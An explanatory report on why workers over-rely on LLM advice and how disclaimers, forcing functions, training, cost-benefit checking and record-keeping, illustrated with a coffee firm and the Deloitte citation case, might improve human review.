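*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their habits with chat records they had donated, and found that they underestimated how often they handed their judgement to LLMs. The study covered personal questions, but workers could easily make the same mistake. Ding and colleagues recorded behaviour directly and found that people seldom checked citations.

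Most workers accept that somebody should check AI's work. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports on 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. When asked what reliable AI means, 35% chose AI with light review and another 35% chose dedicated oversight.

### Confidence and critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who work mainly with information to describe times they had used generative AI in their jobs. The participants gave 936 examples and said whether each had involved critical thinking, such as verifying code or looking for bias in an analysis. People who were more confident that the AI could do the task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to.

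In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) also report from the same survey that people who were confident they could evaluate the AI's output reported more critical thinking, while general trust in AI did not predict it. So a manager who wants to know where staff are likely to skip checks should ask about particular tasks.

These self-reports can't establish that confidence causes less thinking. Someone who didn't check an answer may later tell herself it was because the AI is good at such things. Lee and colleagues also gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have led them to notice or report more of it.

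Less critical thinking doesn't always mean worse work. A person who asks a chatbot to put 50 addresses in alphabetical order has good reason to be confident and little to think about. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's output was right, so it can't show how much of people's confidence was misplaced.

The participants' reasons for not thinking critically can help in choosing a remedy. Some didn't realise it was needed, some were short of time or didn't consider it part of their job, and some didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer. A warning might help the first group, but it wouldn't give anyone more time or knowledge.

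### Disclaimers and specific warnings

Most chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. In one experiment they cite, the standard warning made no detectable difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. People may also learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

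Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard warning, while the others first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some cards covered general LLM risks and others covered risks specific to health. Two groups also read why LLMs make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

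| | Standard line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information (out of 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use an LLM (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards reduced trust, and the health-specific ones reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining why LLMs make errors had no clear additional effect. None of the cards made people more confident about when to use an LLM, and the small fall in confidence shown in the table could be due to chance.

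People who knew more about AI did seem to gain confidence from the cards. But Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions, and this was one of 15 such comparisons, so the finding needs a follow-up.

The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone would have used an LLM more wisely. It also didn't establish that a trust score of 3.13 was too high. Lower trust would help someone who takes medication advice from a chatbot without question, but it would hurt someone who already ignores good advice. Confidence is an imperfect goal too, since a person who has just learned that a decision is difficult may be right to feel less sure.

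Warnings seem more promising when they identify where a system fails. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people catch mistakes and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. At the coffee firm, the bookkeeper would know which invoices to check if she had a warning that the invoice agent often misreads handwritten delivery notes. She would have to update the warning whenever the firm changed models, because the new model might make different errors.

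### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. These might require a user to commit to her own answer before seeing the AI's, or to wait before the advice appears. A user who has already estimated 100 subscribers can compare that with the AI's forecast of 160, and the difference may prompt her to ask why the two disagree.

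In 2021, before ChatGPT, Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of ways to reduce overreliance on AI. Participants made decisions about nutrition with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Lee and colleagues report that forcing participants to engage with the AI's advice reduced overreliance significantly more than showing them simple explanations did. But participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best, which is a problem for a company whose customers can switch to a less demanding product.

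A later test with an LLM had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

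People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" questions, not with having no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. The study therefore doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none, although the researchers write in the abstract that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

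Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they did worse with them. A firm that chose a checking procedure based on what its staff liked could easily choose the wrong one.

The wider evidence is somewhat more favourable. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the methods that have improved reliance, but report that several other interventions had neutral or negative effects.

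### Three remedies tested side by side

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three remedies for misplaced reliance in an experiment with 400 US adults. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy.

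One group received ordinary advice with an explanation. A second also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth received the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. Half of the advice was right.

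| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three remedies reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. With the other two, people also followed less of the right advice, though those falls could be due to chance.

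The simplest remedy did best, which is surprising given how poorly general warnings have done elsewhere. This disclaimer told people what to do, and participants saw it only four times, too few to get used to it. A bookkeeper who sees the same sentence 100 times a month may well stop reading it.

No remedy detectably improved people's final accuracy. Across all the groups, people got 36% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46% right with the AI's advice. If everyone had chosen correctly between their own answer and its answer, they would have reached 62%.

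In the jar task, none of the remedies improved appropriate reliance. Withholding the final estimate made people less likely to move towards both bad advice (57%, compared with 85% for ordinary advice) and good advice (67%, compared with 91%). Advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate. Some people seem to have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

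People's confidence wasn't a good guide either. On the LSAT questions, it rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

People who received ordinary advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice after committing to an answer of their own, so requiring a first answer isn't enough to prevent overreliance. The experiment can't show how much the requirement helps, because everyone had to answer first.

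#### When a remedy does more harm than good

Warier people usually reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, so whether a remedy for overreliance helps depends on how often the advice is right.

Suppose a chatbot contradicts the coffee firm's staff 100 times, and the staff react as people did to the LSAT advice. The firm is considering a version that gives its reasoning but not its answer.

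| Times the chatbot is right | Right answers no longer adopted | Wrong answers no longer adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 4 | 9 or 10 |
| 90 out of 100 | 7 | 2 |

The change increases right answers with the weaker chatbot and reduces them with the better one. The two effects balance when the chatbot is right in about 70 of the 100 disagreements. The true balance point is probably lower, because some people who follow wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. The fall in right answers in the experiment could also have been due to chance.

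A remedy that was useful with the chatbots of 2023 could therefore do harm with those of 2026, even if people respond to it the same way. A firm should try a remedy on a sample of its own work and count the good suggestions its staff reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

### Training

Training could help by teaching people which answers to doubt and how to test them, which a warning can't do. But most of the evidence is about what people know after a course, and much less is about what they do.

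In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing course on how LLMs work scored higher on a test of AI literacy than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4). They did better on data and basic concepts, but not detectably better on recognising AI persuasion or its influence.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that evidence for training educators comes largely from questionnaires, knowledge tests and interviews. They therefore studied what happened after an online course for 87 higher-education teachers. The educators built and tested chatbots, and the researchers analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. As the title indicates, the educators' tests didn't match how people later used the chatbots. The same could happen to a manager who tests an assistant with five neatly worded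 questions before giving it to her staff.

Zhou and colleagues cite research in which tutorials on machine learning reduced overreliance, but note that such effects vary between tasks and users.

Knowledge of the subject also helps people reject wrong AI advice, though perhaps less than employers would hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%.

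Many employers haven't yet chosen an approach. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) concerns guidance on using AI safely, especially on protecting data. An employee could have that guidance and still not know to compare a chatbot's sales figures with the accounts.

### How much checking is worth paying for

People check a chatbot's work more when checking is easy or when they have more to gain from it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce it when they are easy to understand. An employer can make checking easier by having a chatbot show which spreadsheet rows it used.

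A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

**expected saving = chance of a serious error × chance that the check finds it × loss if nobody finds it**

Suppose an hour of the owner's time is worth £40 and she is deciding which of three pieces of advice to spend an hour checking.

| Advice | Chance of a serious error | Chance an hour finds it | Loss | Expected saving |
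|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy memo | 10% | 25% | £20,000 | £500 |
| An email headline | 20% | 20% | £100 | £4 |
| Where to put £40,000 of cash | 5% | 80% | £12,000 | £480 |

She should check the memo and the cash decision. The headline is the most likely to be bad, but she should just try it and look at the sales.

Deciding when to stop checking AI output is harder. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but people checking AI output don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Wilkins concludes that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth", which doesn't follow. Doing the work without AI also takes time, and most employees in Gallup's survey of organisations with AI thought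 it had helped their productivity.

The same calculation suggests when to stop checking. Suppose each hour spent checking the strategy memo has a 25% chance of finding a serious error that earlier hours missed. The first hour saves £500 on average, the second £375 and the third £281. The ninth saves £50 and the tenth only £38, so she should stop after nine hours.

If a better chatbot made serious errors in only 1% of memos, the first hour of checking would save £50 and the second £37.50, so she should stop after one. People who check less as models improve may be acting sensibly, as long as they have good evidence of the improvement and the possible loss hasn't grown.

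These figures are guesses, and an owner who trusts her chatbot too much will underestimate the chance of error. She can partly correct for this by recalculating with a chance several times as high. At 5% instead of 1%, the first hour of checking the memo would save £250, and she should keep checking for seven hours.

### Three decisions at the coffee firm

Suppose the chatbot recommends that the firm start selling to offices, change its spring campaign to offer a free first bag, and move £40,000 into a one-year savings account.

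| Recommendation | What to check | Who should check | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to offices | The facts that could reverse the advice, such as delivery costs and the number of offices within range | The owner, with somebody who has sold to offices | Forecasts of office customers and profit after six and 12 months |
| Offer a free first bag | The profit on each customer who stays, and the cost if twice as many people as expected take the offer | The marketing assistant, and the owner if spending passes a set limit | Forecast and actual numbers of subscribers who stay for a third month |
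| Move the cash | The date and size of the tax bill, the current interest rate and the rules on early withdrawal | The bookkeeper, or a regulated adviser if the advice is to invest | What the firm knew and needed at the time, and whether it had to withdraw early |

For the strategy memo, the owner could ask which single fact would change her mind if it were false. If delivery to an office costs £9 and the memo is based on £4, she needn't spend an hour checking its description of the coffee market. She should check such facts in her own records or with the courier.

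The assistant can check the campaign's arithmetic, but he may not admit that he is unsure about it. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) describes a survey of 10,417 workers in several countries. In the survey, 56% of workers, and 71% of those aged 18 to 29, said AI had made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, adds that newcomers may lack the experience to see where AI is misleading them. The owner could ask the assistant to name the weakest number in every plan, so that raising a doubt becomes part of the job.

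The bookkeeper knows when the tax is due, and the bank's website gives the interest rate and withdrawal rules. These facts are mostly enough to decide where to keep the cash. If the money has to be available in ten months, a one-year account is wrong however good its rate.

Whoever is responsible should write down a forecast before reading each recommendation and keep it from the chatbot, so that the firm has an independent answer to compare with the advice. After 30 campaign changes, the owner could look at the ten or so cases where she and the chatbot disagreed and check which was closer to the result. Ten cases can reveal only a large difference in accuracy, but her memory would probably be a worse guide, since she is likely to remember mostly the successes and the disasters.

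The record should include advice she rejected. If she records only the suggestions she tried, she will learn how often she accepts bad ones but not how often she rejects good ones. She can sometimes test a rejected headline on a small scale, but for a rejected strategy she may only be able to watch a competitor that tries something similar.

It also helps to record how long each check took and whether it found anything. If 20 hours of checking headlines have turned up nothing that mattered, she can stop checking them. If three of the last ten strategy memos contained a serious mistake, the 10% in her calculation was probably too low.

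### When unchecked work reaches a client

In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report on the automated enforcement of welfare rules. The report contained references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that its staff had used GPT-4o. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

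Checking 150 references at three minutes each would have taken one person only seven and a half hours, and a nonexistent paper is much easier to detect than a poor judgement about policy. Even if the recommendations were sound, a client that finds invented evidence has good reason to doubt the parts it can't check.

Professionals generally can't pass the blame to the software. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had made up. The courts treated these as failures by the lawyers to verify their work. Air Canada was also held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. A disclaimer to a client that errors are possible doesn't necessarily free the sender from checking for them.

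People may check work more carefully if they face consequences for errors they could have prevented. This works poorly if they have no time to check or can't see the sources. It may also lead people to hide their use of AI. In Resume Now's survey, 15% of workers said they had used AI without telling their manager. A colleague who doesn't know that AI wrote a report can't look for the errors AI tends to make. A firm could ask whoever sends work to a client to state which parts AI produced and who checked them, and include time for this in the price.

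Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

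These rules cover only high-risk systems, which include AI for recruiting staff, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and marking students' work, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. They don't cover a chatbot that recommends a price for coffee, but they probably would cover AI that ranked job applicants if the firm opened a warehouse in Dublin. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

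The Act is right to require competence and authority as well as awareness. The medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard warning knew that the chatbot could be wrong, but they used its advice in much the same way as those who didn't see the warning. A recruiter in Dublin with 200 ranked applications and one afternoon to read them may be aware of automation bias and still interview the top five. She would be more likely to find the AI's mistakes if the firm gave her time to read a random sample of the low-ranked applications.
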